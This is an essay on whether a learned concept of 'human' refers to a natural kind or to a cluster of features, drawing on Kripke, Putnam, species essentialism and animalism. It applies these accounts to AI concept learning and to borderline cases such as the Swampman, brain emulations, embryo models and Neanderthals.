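# What a learned concept of "human" refers to: a natural kind or a cluster of features

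## What is the difference between referring to a kind and matching a description?

A concept of "human" is a way of sorting things into humans and everything else. It includes a person so badly disfigured by burns that they hardly look human, but not a lifelike wax figure. There are two possible explanations. The concept may refer to a kind of thing, in which case appearance is only evidence of membership. Or it may cover whatever shares enough features with the standard examples, in which case appearance is only some of the relevant features. Others include having a pulse, which the wax figure lacks, and talking, which the disfigured person does.

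The dispute took its present form in the 1970s, when the philosophers Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked the view that a word refers to whatever matches a description. They argued mostly about words such as "gold", "water" and "tiger". The same question now arises for AI systems, which learn the category "human" from examples in which ancestry, anatomy, speech and consciousness nearly always occur together.

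Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the things it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mental states and pictures, as well as names, among the things that can refer. The extension of a concept is the set of all the things it applies to. Putnam pointed out that this is an idealisation, because a thing is either in a set or not, while many things are borderline cases of a concept such as "tree".

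He also used an example to distinguish a concept from its extension. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but are different concepts. Someone who learned a category from such creatures could have acquired either concept, and we couldn't tell which from how they sorted creatures until they encountered one that had only a heart or only a kidney.

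### Descriptions and clusters

On the older view, descriptivism, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. In the simple form, a thing must fit all of a single description. "Aristotle", for example, refers to whoever was the last great philosopher of antiquity. General words work the same way. According to *Naming and Necessity*, John Stuart Mill defined "human being" by rationality, animality and certain physical features, so that having all of them is necessary and sufficient for being human.

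Any such list of defining properties has exceptions. A dictionary may define tigers as four-legged, yet nobody finds "a three-legged tiger" contradictory. Later descriptivists therefore replaced the single description with a cluster. On their view, speakers associate many properties with a word, some of which count more than others, and the word refers to whatever has enough of them, so no single property is required. Putnam held this view of "man", in the sense of "human", before he changed his mind. Åsa Wikforss recounts in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* that in 1962 he classed "man" as a cluster term, along with "crow", and contrasted both with one-criterion words such as "bachelor".

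### Ignorance and error

Kripke had two main arguments against description theories of reference, and he gave them first for proper names. One, the argument from ignorance, is that people can refer to someone without knowing enough to describe that person uniquely. If asked who Richard Feynman was, many people will say "a physicist or something", which fits Murray Gell-Mann equally well. If that description determined whom the name refers to, these speakers would be talking about nobody in particular, but they are talking about Feynman.

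The other argument, from error, is that a name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the description speakers associate with it. Many people have heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. People who say "Gödel proved incompleteness" would still be talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him, even though the description fits Schmidt. Giuseppe Peano is a real example. Most people know him only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that carry his name, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. People who misattribute the axioms to Peano are still referring to Peano, not Dedekind. Replacing the single description with a cluster doesn't help much, because everything a speaker believes about a person can be true of someone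 else, or of no one.

Kripke replaced descriptions with what philosophers now call the causal theory of reference, which holds that a term refers to what its use traces back to, whatever description its users attach to it. For example, parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker intends to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. A speaker at the far end of the chain can therefore refer to that person without knowing anything that singles him out or remembering where the name came from.

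Kripke insisted that his causal account was a better picture of reference, not a finished theory, and he pointed out some of its problems himself. For example, a causal chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to the saint. So a causal connection is not enough, and Kripke did not try to state exactly what else reference needs.

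The extension to kinds is the part that matters for "human". In *Naming and Necessity*, a kind word starts from a sample. Gold, for example, is the substance that almost all of *these* items consist of. The ignorance and error arguments then run much as before. If people discovered that an optical illusion common around gold mines had made blue metal look yellow, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Explorers might also find animals that look exactly like tigers but turn out, on dissection, to be reptiles. Nobody would conclude that some tigers are reptiles. Having most of the familiar features is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger. The "almost all" allows for impurities in the sample. If a few of the original nuggets were iron pyrites (fool's gold), they were never gold, even though they were among the examples used to introduce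 the word.

### Twin Earth

Putnam independently reached similar conclusions and gave the most famous argument for them. He published a short version in *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) and the long version two years later.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches this one in nearly every detail. Its inhabitants speak English, and the liquid they call "water" fills their lakes, tastes like water and quenches thirst. But it is not H2O. It has a long and complicated formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, no one on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. In Putnam's scenario, Oscar, a man living on Earth that year, and his counterpart on Twin Earth are exact duplicates in their thoughts, feelings and beliefs about what they call "water". (A human body is largely water, so the duplication can't be perfect, but the argument doesn't depend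 on that.) Oscar's word still applies to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, so what is in a speaker's head does not settle a word's extension, the set of things it applies to.

Putnam holds that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, so chemists did not later narrow the word. His argument is based on how people teach the word by pointing. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" presupposes that it contains the same liquid as most of what the community has been calling "water". If that is true, the sample sets a standard, and anything is water if it is the same liquid as the sample. If the glass holds gin, the presupposition is false and no standard is set. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their important physical properties, which may take centuries to discover. Oscar's tests (clear, drinkable, falls as rain) pick out the standard but do not define the word, so he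 would have been wrong to call a flask of XYZ water in 1750, though he would have done so.

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head. It relies on the idea of a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone classifies by it. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, described natural kinds as classes in which some deep-lying mechanism holds together or explains the usual features. Many philosophers add that a kind has an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry explains as a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for membership.

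What a word refers to can depend on other people as well as on chemistry. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because other people in his linguistic community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and it is a form of deference to experts. Similarly, a couple buying wedding rings want real gold, but neither of them needs to know how to test the metal as long as somebody does.

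Putnam allowed that some words for kinds have no hidden structure behind them. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turn out to have a common cause, while others are only a cluster of symptoms. "Jade" covers two minerals that have the same texture but different chemistry. If the stuff in Earth's lakes had shared only its surface features, anything with enough of those features would have been water. He also allowed that which properties are "important" depends on people's interests. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had silicon-based chemistry, he thought whether they counted as tigers would depend on the context.

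Philosophers still dispute the externalist account of kind words, so the philosopher Sawyer's remark to the *New Statesman*, "We're all externalists now," overstates the agreement. Häggqvist and Wikforss, in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2018), argued that the account depends on an untenable view of kinds as having hidden microscopic essences. Raatikainen, in *Natural kind terms again* (2021), replied that the account is in better shape than they allow. The objection is strongest for living things, where it is least obvious what would define a kind as H2O defines water. The arguments from ignorance and error seem harder to refute, since they rest on ordinary cases in which people talk about a thing despite knowing little about it or being wrong about it.

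### Two rules for "human"

We can write both accounts as rules. Let E be the set of examples from which someone learned the concept, and let x be any new thing.

- **Cluster reading:** x is human if S(x, E) > t, where S measures how similar x is to the examples over some weighted list of features, and t is a threshold.
- **Kind reading:** x is human if x bears the relation K to most members of E, where K is the relation of being the same kind of thing.

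Neither rule is complete. The cluster reading needs a list of features, their weights and a threshold, and different choices change what counts as human. The wax figure counts if the list includes only looks, but not if it also requires a pulse and a body temperature. The kind reading needs no such list, but it does need a relation K, which the examples alone don't determine. Every person in E is also a primate, a mammal and a thinking being, so something else has to establish whether K is belonging to the same species, belonging to the same order of mammals or having the same sort of mind.

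A mislabelled example also has different effects under the two rules. Suppose a few shop mannequins in E are labelled "human". On the cluster reading, they shift the boundary towards mannequins, so other mannequins count as slightly more human. On the kind reading, they are excluded because they do not bear K to most of the other examples, just as fool's gold would be excluded from a set of gold samples, and the boundary stays where it was.

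"Whatever is of the same kind as most of these" is itself a description, as a descriptivist could point out. Kripke conceded a version of this point, which he credited to Robert Nozick. He granted that if anyone produced a complete theory of reference, "the thing that meets the theory's conditions" would be a description that always fits. The older theorists, however, had in mind descriptions made up of features a speaker could list or look for. A speaker can understand every word of the same-kind description and still have no idea which things it covers, because that depends on what the examples are really like.

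The kind reading therefore also requires that humans share a common nature of the right sort, which is a question for biology and metaphysics. If they don't, then on Putnam's own account the surface features determine reference, and the two readings no longer differ.

### How a network acquires the category

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The most direct way to teach it a category is to give it labeled examples, such as photographs marked "human" or "not human." The network computes a score for each photograph, and a training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, photographs with humans in them score high and the rest score low, and the scores are usually right for new photographs too. A language model learns the word "human" without such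 labels, through training to predict text, but its values are adjusted on the same principle. In both cases the result is a learned concept, which is an internal state or procedure, produced by training, that the system uses to sort things into a category. The system's criterion is the test it actually applies when sorting.

The training data cannot show which of the two rules a network has learned. People in the data who have human parents also have human bodies, and nearly all of them talk and are conscious. As in the example of the heart and the kidney, a network that tracked any one of these features, or a weighted sum of them, would give the same answers as one that somehow tracked the kind, so training would produce no error that distinguished them. The two rules can give different answers only for borderline entities, which have some of the usual features of a human and lack others,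 and ordinary data contain very few of those.

A network applies the cluster rule when it computes a score and compares it with a cut-off, but this does not settle what its concept refers to, because a criterion and an extension are different things. Oscar also sorted liquids by their surface features in 1750, yet if Putnam is right, his word applied only to H2O. But he intended to use the word for the same stuff as the samples, and he was ready to be corrected. Putnam imagined showing Archimedes a piece of false gold that had passed every ancient test, then letting him watch it melt or conduct differently from the other pieces. Archimedes would have begun to doubt that it was gold before anyone explained the theory to him. It is much less clear whether anything in a trained network plays the role of Oscar's intention and his readiness to be corrected, since a classifier that gives a wax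 figure a high score does not assess it further.

When an AI system learns "human" from examples, its concept might cover everything of the same kind as the people in them, or everything that resembles those people enough. A powerful system told to preserve humans might guard a city of lifelike copies while letting some unusual people die. It would have misapplied its concept if the concept refers to a kind, but applied it correctly if the concept only requires enough resemblance.

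## Is there a kind "human" for a concept to refer to?

The kind reading works only if the people in the examples belong to a kind with a boundary of its own. Chemists found such a boundary for water in its composition, H2O. The obvious counterpart for humans is the species *Homo sapiens*, but nobody has found an internal feature of its members that defines the species in the same way.

### Why species are unlike water

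Water molecules differ very little from each other, whereas almost every person has a different genome. Some people have 47 chromosomes instead of 46, some have no legs, and some never learn to speak. According to a review of *Biological Essentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this kind of variation is one reason many biologists and philosophers came to think that there need not be any internal property that all members of a species have and nothing else has. Each member may instead share many properties with most of the others, as members of a family do.

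No single gene defines the human species. Most human genes also occur in chimpanzees, and many occur in mice. Even if all humans and only humans carried some variant today, carrying it would not be what makes them human. A mutation could disable the variant in an egg cell, and the resulting child might be ill but would still be human. Biologists could also insert the variant into a mouse, which would remain a mouse.

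Gradual evolution raises a different problem. Every animal seems to belong to the same species as its parents, yet people descend from fish. Any exact boundary between species along that line of descent would therefore separate a parent from a nearly identical child. Chemical elements don't form such a gradual series, because no atom has a number of protons between 79 and 80.

These difficulties matter for reference because externalists usually assume, as Michael Weisberg points out in *Water is not H2O*, that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise match the kinds scientists recognise. Without that match, chemists could not discover in a laboratory which things the everyday word "water" applies to. It is not even obvious which scientific grouping would match "human", since some anthropologists apply the word to every member of the genus *Homo*, of which *Homo sapiens* is only one species.

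### Lineages and ancestry

If members of a species need not share an inner property, perhaps their history unites them. The biologist Michael Ghiselin went further in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974). He proposed that a species is an individual, in the logician's sense of one particular thing, rather than a class of similar things. It follows that a species' name is a proper name, that the species has no defining properties, and that organisms are its parts rather than its members. Ghiselin compared species in evolutionary theory to firms in economics. An employee belongs to a firm because he has a place in it, whether or not he resembles his colleagues.

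Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued for the same view on the grounds that species can play their role in evolution only if they are historical entities, located in a particular place and time. A species begins somewhere, changes, sometimes splits and eventually dies out, whereas gold does none of these things. If all the gold in the universe vanished and an exploding star later produced more, the new metal would still be gold, but birds just like dodos that evolved from some other stock would not be dodos. *What is an individual*, an essay on the website Evolving Thoughts, applies the contrast to people, arguing that a gold atom can turn up anywhere but humanoids on another planet would not be *Homo sapiens* even if they were identical to us.

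The view that species are individuals simplifies the theory of reference. If "*Homo sapiens*" is a proper name, Kripke's arguments about Feynman and Gödel apply to it directly, without a separate theory for kind words. A speaker could refer to the human lineage while being wrong about what its members are typically like. The relation K in the kind reading would be membership in the same lineage. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, reports that this view remains dominant, at least among biologists.

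Its oddest claim is that people are parts of their species. A liver cut out of a body soon dies, but a woman living alone on an island is as human as anyone else. Many philosophers therefore still emphasize history but treat species as kinds. For them, the essence of a species lies in ancestry, which is a relation to other organisms and so can't be found by examining the organism alone. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, describes this as the consensus, though he rejects it. He quotes Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, who wrote that the properties that make something a platypus are "historical or relational", and Samir Okasha, who described species as chunks of the genealogical network.

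Ancestry correctly classifies the cases that genes got wrong, since the child with the disabled gene has human parents and the mouse with the inserted gene has mouse parents. But "has human parents" can't be the whole condition, because it uses the word it is supposed to define and because the first humans didn't have human parents. Descent from a particular ancestor can't be the whole condition either, since humans and chimpanzees share all their ancestors from before the two lines separated. Anyone who defines humans by ancestry has to specify when the human lineage began, perhaps at the point where one population split from another, and that requires a theory of which splits produce new species. Devitt presses defenders of this view to say exactly what the wholly relational essence is.

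### The case for an inner essence

Michael Devitt has argued since 2008 that the consensus is wrong and that a species has an essence that is at least partly internal and mostly genetic. His main argument, in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism*, starts from the generalisations that biologists make about the bodies and behaviour of a species, such as that Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African rhinoceroses have two. History can explain how the two lineages came to differ, but not how a particular calf grows one horn, which depends on something inside the calf. Devitt concludes that the structures responsible for such regularities are part of what makes an animal a member of its species.

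Opponents point out that the definitions of "species" biologists use are relational. On one of them, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another. Devitt replies that such definitions mainly concern what makes a group a species, and explain little about what makes an organism a member of one species and not another. These are different questions, just as nobody could work out who is French from a definition of "nation".

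His explanatory argument is less convincing. Certain genes may explain why Indian rhinoceroses typically grow one horn, but a calf that lacks those genes and grows no horn is still an Indian rhinoceros. The cause of a species' typical features may therefore be only typical of its members, and need not be what makes an animal a member.

In *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2021) tries to answer two further criticisms, that inner essences conflict with biological variation and that they add needless metaphysics to biology. A defender can reduce the conflict with variation by allowing the essence to be a broad range of genomes with vague edges. But then being human means having a genome similar enough to those of most humans, which is the cluster reading applied to DNA instead of to looks and speech.

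### Clusters held together by a mechanism

Richard Boyd accepted that a kind might be a cluster of features. In 1988, while defending a theory of ethics, he introduced the homeostatic property cluster, a kind defined by features that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The word "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes such as those that keep body temperature steady.

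In humans, the cluster includes walking upright, having a large brain, growing up slowly and talking. Several processes keep these features together. Interbreeding spreads genes through the population, embryos develop in much the same way, and children learn to talk from the adults around them. No single feature is necessary, so a person who never speaks still counts as human on this account. The cluster can also form and dissolve gradually, so there need not have been a first human. Because the same processes lie behind the features, finding some of them in a new case is good evidence that the others are present, which would not be true of an arbitrary grouping such as red things that weigh a kilogram.

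Boyd's account blurs the choice between the two readings of "human". In the notation used earlier, where S(x, E) is the similarity of a new thing x to the examples E, and t is a threshold, we can write it as follows:

- **Homeostatic cluster:** x is human if S(x, E) > t, and x has the shared features because of M, the mechanism that keeps them together in most of E.

The first half of this rule is the cluster reading. The second half adds the kind reading's fact behind the appearances, which people can be wrong about for centuries. Someone who accepts Boyd's account can therefore say that "human" refers to a natural kind and also that some things are human only to a degree. Features now matter on both readings, but the readings still differ on whether something is human if it has the features for some other reason, such as a copy made in a factory.

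The mechanism, M, may also help determine how much each feature counts, which the plain cluster reading fails to specify. If M ties speech closely to the rest of the cluster and eye colour only loosely, speech should count for more. The weights would then depend on facts about the world rather than on the choices of whoever does the sorting.

Critics of the account object that many species have no single cluster of features. Male mallards have green heads and curled tail feathers, while females have neither, and a caterpillar has little in common with the butterfly it becomes. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* responds by redefining "occurring together" in terms of information. Roughly, features belong together if observing one helps predict the others. A green head helps predict curled tail feathers, even though half of all mallards lack both. Members of a kind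 then need not resemble one another much, which takes the account further from the ordinary idea of a cluster.

A harder objection is that biologists tend to classify by ancestry when it conflicts with similarity. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has a sighted form that lives in rivers and a pale, eyeless form that lives in caves, and biologists usually assign both to one species. Boyd can treat common descent as one of the mechanisms, but if descent always outweighs the features, the features no longer affect membership and his account becomes the ancestry view. Another question is how to divide up the mechanisms. Pregnancy and suckling help keep human features together, but they do the same for every other mammal, so whether M defines humans, apes or mammals depends on which processes we include in it.

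### Persons, agents and conscious subjects

All of these accounts treat "human" as a biological category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* also describes an approach that starts from the point of view of someone taking part in human life rather than a scientist observing it. From that point of view, the important thing about the people in the examples may be their minds.

The three main candidates for a psychological kind are persons, rational agents and conscious subjects. The philosopher John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can reason, reflect and consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. A rational agent can understand reasons and act on them. A conscious subject is anything that has experiences. A healthy adult is all three, but a newborn baby is presumably conscious without being able to weigh reasons or think about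 its past. A dog is presumably conscious too, so consciousness alone is too broad a condition for being human.

Personhood is also a poor definition of "human". Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, observes that gods or angels might be people without being animals, and that human embryos and patients in a permanent vegetative state are human animals, though we might not want to call them people. Locke did not offer "person" as a definition of "human". He thought that we would still call a creature of our own shape a man if it had no more reason than a parrot, and that a parrot that could philosophise would still be only a very clever parrot.

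Personhood bears on the question anyway, because it might be what we ourselves most basically are. Olson denies this. He defends animalism, the view that each of us is identical with an animal, so that you and a certain human organism are one and the same thing. His argument has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.

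It follows that you are the animal. Anyone who rejects this must deny that human animals exist, that they can think, or that we are the thinking things located where we are.

Olson estimates that nine out of ten philosophers who write about personal identity nevertheless reject animalism or make claims incompatible with it. He traces this to their belief that a person survives through some continuity of mental life, which they often support with a thought experiment. Surgeons move your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another person's empty skull. The patient who wakes up has your memories and believes she is you, and most people who hear the story agree with her. But the surgeons have only moved an organ from one animal to another, and the first animal may still be breathing. If you went with the cerebrum and the animal stayed behind, you were never that animal.

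Derek Parfit agreed that you would go with the cerebrum, and he also answered Olson's three premises. He argued that each of us is the conscious, thinking and controlling part of a human animal, so we are not human beings if "human being" means the animal. An animal thinks by having a part that thinks, just as it digests food by having a stomach that digests it. The chair therefore does not contain two rival thinkers, because the person thinks directly and the animal thinks only in the sense that one of its parts does.

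Parfit also cited the case of Nancy Cruzan, an American woman whose cerebrum stopped working in 1983 while her brain stem kept her body alive. Her parents won the right to have her feeding tube removed, and her heart stopped in 1990. They put both dates on her gravestone, the first as the day she departed and the second as the day she was at peace.

In *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* (2015), Olson replied that Parfit's proposal has metaphysical problems of its own and conflicts with every theory on which a person survives through psychological continuity, including Parfit's. If a machine erased your brain and copied its contents into someone else's, the more permissive of these theories imply that you would now be in the other body, even though no part of your animal would have gone there. Parfit's own theory required enough of the same brain to survive, so this case does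 not count against it.

Olson and Parfit both use "human being" for the animal, but they disagree about whether we are human beings in that sense. This matters for preserving humans with a powerful AI system, because people who want that presumably hope to be preserved themselves. If Parfit is right, a system could keep every human animal alive while all the people were gone, as Cruzan's parents believed she was for seven years. But if Olson is right, Cruzan was still alive during those years, and a system that protected only thinking, self-aware beings would have failed to protect her.

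### The conditions for being human

Ordinary people satisfy nearly all of these accounts at once, which leaves open what could make a concept refer to one of the kinds instead of another. The accounts set the following conditions:

| Account | Something is human if... |
|---|---|
| Hidden structure, as with water | it has an internal property that all and only humans share |
| Species as an individual (Ghiselin, Hull) | it is part of the *Homo sapiens* lineage |
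| Ancestry as essence (Sterelny and Griffiths, Okasha) | it descends from the founding population through a line that has not split off into another species |
| Partly inner essence (Devitt) | it has the mostly genetic structure that explains typical human features, perhaps along with the right ancestry |
| Homeostatic property cluster (Boyd) | it has enough of the typical features, and has them because of the usual mechanism |
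| Person (Locke) | it can think of itself as the same thinking thing at different times |
| Rational agent | it can understand reasons and act on them |
| Conscious subject | it has experiences |

Being one of *us* means being a human organism on Olson's view, and being the conscious, thinking part of one on Parfit's.

### Did the word have a boundary before anyone drew it?

Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* gives a reason to doubt that one of these conditions is correct and the others are mistakes. LaPorte opposes the tradition of Kripke and Putnam, which holds that scientists discover the essence of a kind without changing the meaning of the word for it. On that view, people who called whales fish had always been wrong, and zoologists found this out. LaPorte argues that the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of those earlier speakers,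 because their use of "fish" did not determine whether the word applied to every animal that looked and swam like a fish. Zoologists then made the word more precise, in a way that made the sentence true.

Jade is a real case that resembles Twin Earth. The Chinese had long applied their word for jade to one mineral, nephrite, when they encountered another, jadeite, that looked similar but had a different microscopic structure. As Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* points out, Putnam's theory implies that they should have refused to call the new mineral jade. After some debate, they called it jade too, though on LaPorte's view refusing would have been just as correct.

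Gem names also show that sharing a structure is not enough for two stones to share a name. People once used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, and later extended it to blue stones with basically the same make-up. They did not extend "ruby" in this way, so a blue stone with the same structure as a ruby is called a sapphire.

Defenders of Putnam can reply that "jade" is a poor test. The carvers and buyers who use the word care about how a stone looks and wears, so the word's history may reveal little about words whose users want to track a scientific kind. Isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ in weight, are a better test. When chemists discovered them, they could have counted atoms of different weights as different elements, but they chose to classify atoms by the charge of the nucleus. LaPorte's supporters can say that earlier uses of "lead" did not require this choice. But nuclear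 charge explains nearly all of an element's chemical behaviour, and weight explains very little of it. If earlier chemists used "lead" to refer to whatever explained that behaviour, the word already had the boundary that later chemists described.

LaPorte's argument that vagueness leaves room for choice applies only to cases that earlier usage left open. Fool's gold was not gold even before chemists could explain why, and no sensible refinement of "human" would include wax figures or exclude people with burns.

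"Human" probably leaves more cases open than "gold" did. Nuclear charge had no serious competitor as an explanation of how elements behave. With humans, ancestry explains how the species arose, genes and development explain our bodies, and personhood explains much of why we treat one another as we do. It is also unclear whether biologists, doctors or courts would settle the matter, since all have some claim to. If a being met some of the conditions in the table but not others, there might be no fact yet about whether it was human. In that case, the way people now use the word would contain no answer for an AI system to learn. If the system had to classify the being anyway, its training would in effect have made the choice that LaPorte leaves to later experts.

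## Which borderline entities does each reading count as human?

Entities that meet only some of these conditions already exist, and people may one day build others. The accounts of "human" disagree about eight cases: an exact copy of a man that formed by chance, a computer emulation of a brain, an embryo compared with a laboratory model of one, a cancer cell line, a Neanderthal, a permanently unconscious body, a machine that passes for a person, and a heavily gene-edited descendant.

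### Minds without human parents

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, discusses a 1987 story by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called the Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless thought that the Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, having never met them, and could not mean anything by the sounds he made.

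A whole-brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces the workings of one person's brain closely enough to have that person's memories and answer as they would. Nobody has yet made one of a human. An emulation would resemble the person because engineers had copied the brain, whereas the Swampman resembles Davidson by chance.

A machine can also pass for a person without copying anyone in particular. Chatbots can already do so in text conversations, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A machine would also need a lifelike body to pass in person.

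### Living human tissue

An ordinary embryo has human parents but, in its first weeks, no face, limbs or mind. Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, define an embryo by its origin in the fertilisation of an egg or an equivalent process such as cloning. Researchers can now build something similar without an egg or sperm, starting from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into every type of cell in the adult body. These come from early embryos or from reprogrammed adult cells, such as skin cells. Under the right conditions, the stem cells arrange themselves into a structure that resembles all or part of an early embryo.

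A blastoid resembles the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms five or six days after fertilisation. A gastruloid lacks the tissues that would form a placenta, but it imitates gastrulation, the stage in the third week when the body's basic plan forms. Martinez Arias and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2026 and found that attempts to model the whole human embryo had mostly got no further than the start of gastrulation, and succeeded only occasionally.

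In a study published in *Cell* that June, a team led by Yu Leqian, a biologist in Beijing, used a tiny device to place different types of cells in exact positions. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researchers Develop World-first Human Embryo Model for Organ Growth* (2026), more than 80 percent of the models reproduced key steps of development, and their mix of cells closely matched that of a 21-day-old embryo. The academy's *Researchers Build Human Disc-Gastruloid Model to Recreate Early Primitive Streak Formation* (2026) reports that the models contained regions similar to the forerunners of the spinal cord and the gut, and that some contracted spontaneously. Yu regards the models as complex organoids, or pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory, and not as living organisms.

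Most countries' laws also distinguish embryo models from embryos, but Australia's treat blastoids as equivalent to embryos, so researchers there may grow them for only 14 days. Japan's guidelines, revised in 2026, treat current models as distinct from embryos but ban using the models for reproduction (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026, *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight*).

Some laboratories want to make a stem cell-based model that nobody could tell from an embryo. According to *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, it would have the same structure and functions as an embryo and differ only in its origin. The 2025 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which Lewis and Holm (2026) examine in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, prohibit placing a human model in a uterus, so researchers are not allowed to test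 directly whether such a model could become a baby.

Martinez Arias and colleagues describe an indirect test instead. A human embryo model might deserve the legal treatment of an embryo if it develops accurately up to an agreed limit, and if equivalent models in several other species, especially monkeys, grow into living, fertile animals. Lewis and Holm object to treating the animal results as decisive, because early development differs between species. The test also conflicts with defining an embryo by fertilisation, since a perfect model would pass the test without fitting that definition.

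The HeLa cell line began as a sample of a cervical tumour that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. She died later that year, but the cells have been dividing in laboratories ever since. Scientists have derived more than 300 strains from them, according to *HeLa-CCL2 cell heterogeneity studied by single-cell DNA and RNA sequencing*, and have used them in more than 70,000 publications.

HeLa cells are no longer typical human cells, and may never have been. In *The Genomic and Transcriptomic Landscape of a HeLa Cell Line*, Landry, Pyl and colleagues (2013) found highly abnormal numbers of chromosomes and rearrangements suggesting that some chromosomes had once shattered. The cells also differ between laboratories. In *High variability of genomic instability and gene expression profiling*, Frattini, Fabbri and colleagues (2015) compared four batches and found that the gains and losses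 of DNA varied so much that the same experiment could lead to different conclusions.

Unlike a cell line, a body that has permanently lost consciousness has a complete human anatomy. Patients in a permanent vegetative state, such as Nancy Cruzan, are the usual example. Doctors sometimes wrongly conclude that a patient is unaware, so we have to assume here that the diagnosis is correct.

### Relatives before and after us

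Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* estimates that their line separated from ours 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, while Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, estimates 694,000 to 825,000. The two lines later interbred, and people without recent African ancestry get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* reports that some early modern humans in Europe had a Neanderthal ancestor only 10 to 20 generations back.

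Genes had also passed from the modern human line to Neanderthals, but much earlier. About 5 percent of the Neanderthals' main genome came from that line, as did all their mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass on, and their Y chromosomes, which fathers pass to sons. David Reich, a geneticist at Harvard, points out that this combination is unlikely to have arisen by chance. If modern humans contributed 5 percent of the ancestry, the chance of both their mitochondrial DNA and their Y chromosome replacing the Neanderthal versions at random is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

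Reich therefore proposes that early modern humans spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago and mated with the local people as they advanced. The newcomers at the front of the expansion were few, so they absorbed many local genes, and their rapid growth then multiplied those genes. In a simulation on a grid of 400 local populations, the newcomers replaced the locals but typically kept only a small fraction of their original genes. If the newcomers' men stayed in their birth groups and women joined from other groups, the newcomers' Y chromosomes survived automatically, but their mitochondrial DNA survived only if it gave carriers an advantage of at least about 5 percent.

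The simulation shows only that the proposal is possible. If it is true, Neanderthals were a population of early modern humans who had about 95 percent of their genes replaced by genes from an older branch. Whether they belong to our lineage would then depend on whether we trace genes or populations, and an ancestry theory would have to specify which.

Suppose biologists someday edit the genomes of some people's children so heavily that the children look like nobody alive today, although they talk, remember and plan as we do. These gene-edited descendants belong to the human lineage as long as they keep having children with unedited people. If they began to have children only with each other, they might eventually become a new species.

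### The verdicts

The table applies five accounts to these cases. In the ancestry column, an entity counts as human if it descends from the founding human population through a line that has not split off. The biological column uses Boyd's homeostatic property cluster, which requires enough of the typical features and the usual mechanism behind them. The psychological column uses Locke's notion of a person, a being that can think of itself as the same thinking thing at different times.

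The last two columns apply the cluster reading to text and images, two kinds of data an AI system could learn from. Text mostly describes people as having names, relatives, memories and conversations, while images show faces and bodies. These entries follow from the rule and are not measurements of any model. They also leave out people's written opinions about embryos or Neanderthals, which a language model might repeat. "Open" marks a case that can't be decided from the theory alone.

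| Entity | Ancestry | Biological property cluster | Psychological kind | Cluster learned from text | Cluster learned from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman | No | No: has the features by chance | Open: does he have thoughts? | Yes | Yes |
| Whole-brain emulation | No | No | Open: can a program think? | Yes | No |
| Embryo | Yes | Open: has the mechanism, but few features yet | No | No | No |
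| Stem-cell embryo model | Open: has human cells, but no fertilisation | No, so far | No | No | No |
| HeLa cell line | Open: has it split off? | No | No | No | No |
| Neanderthal | Open: do we trace genes or populations? | Yes, to a high degree | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently unconscious body | Yes | Yes | No | Open: has a name and relatives, but no speech | Yes |
| Machine that passes for a person | No | No | Open: does it think? | Yes | Open: does it have a lifelike body? |
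| Gene-edited descendant | Yes, until its line splits off | Open: how many features remain? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why the Swampman might not be human

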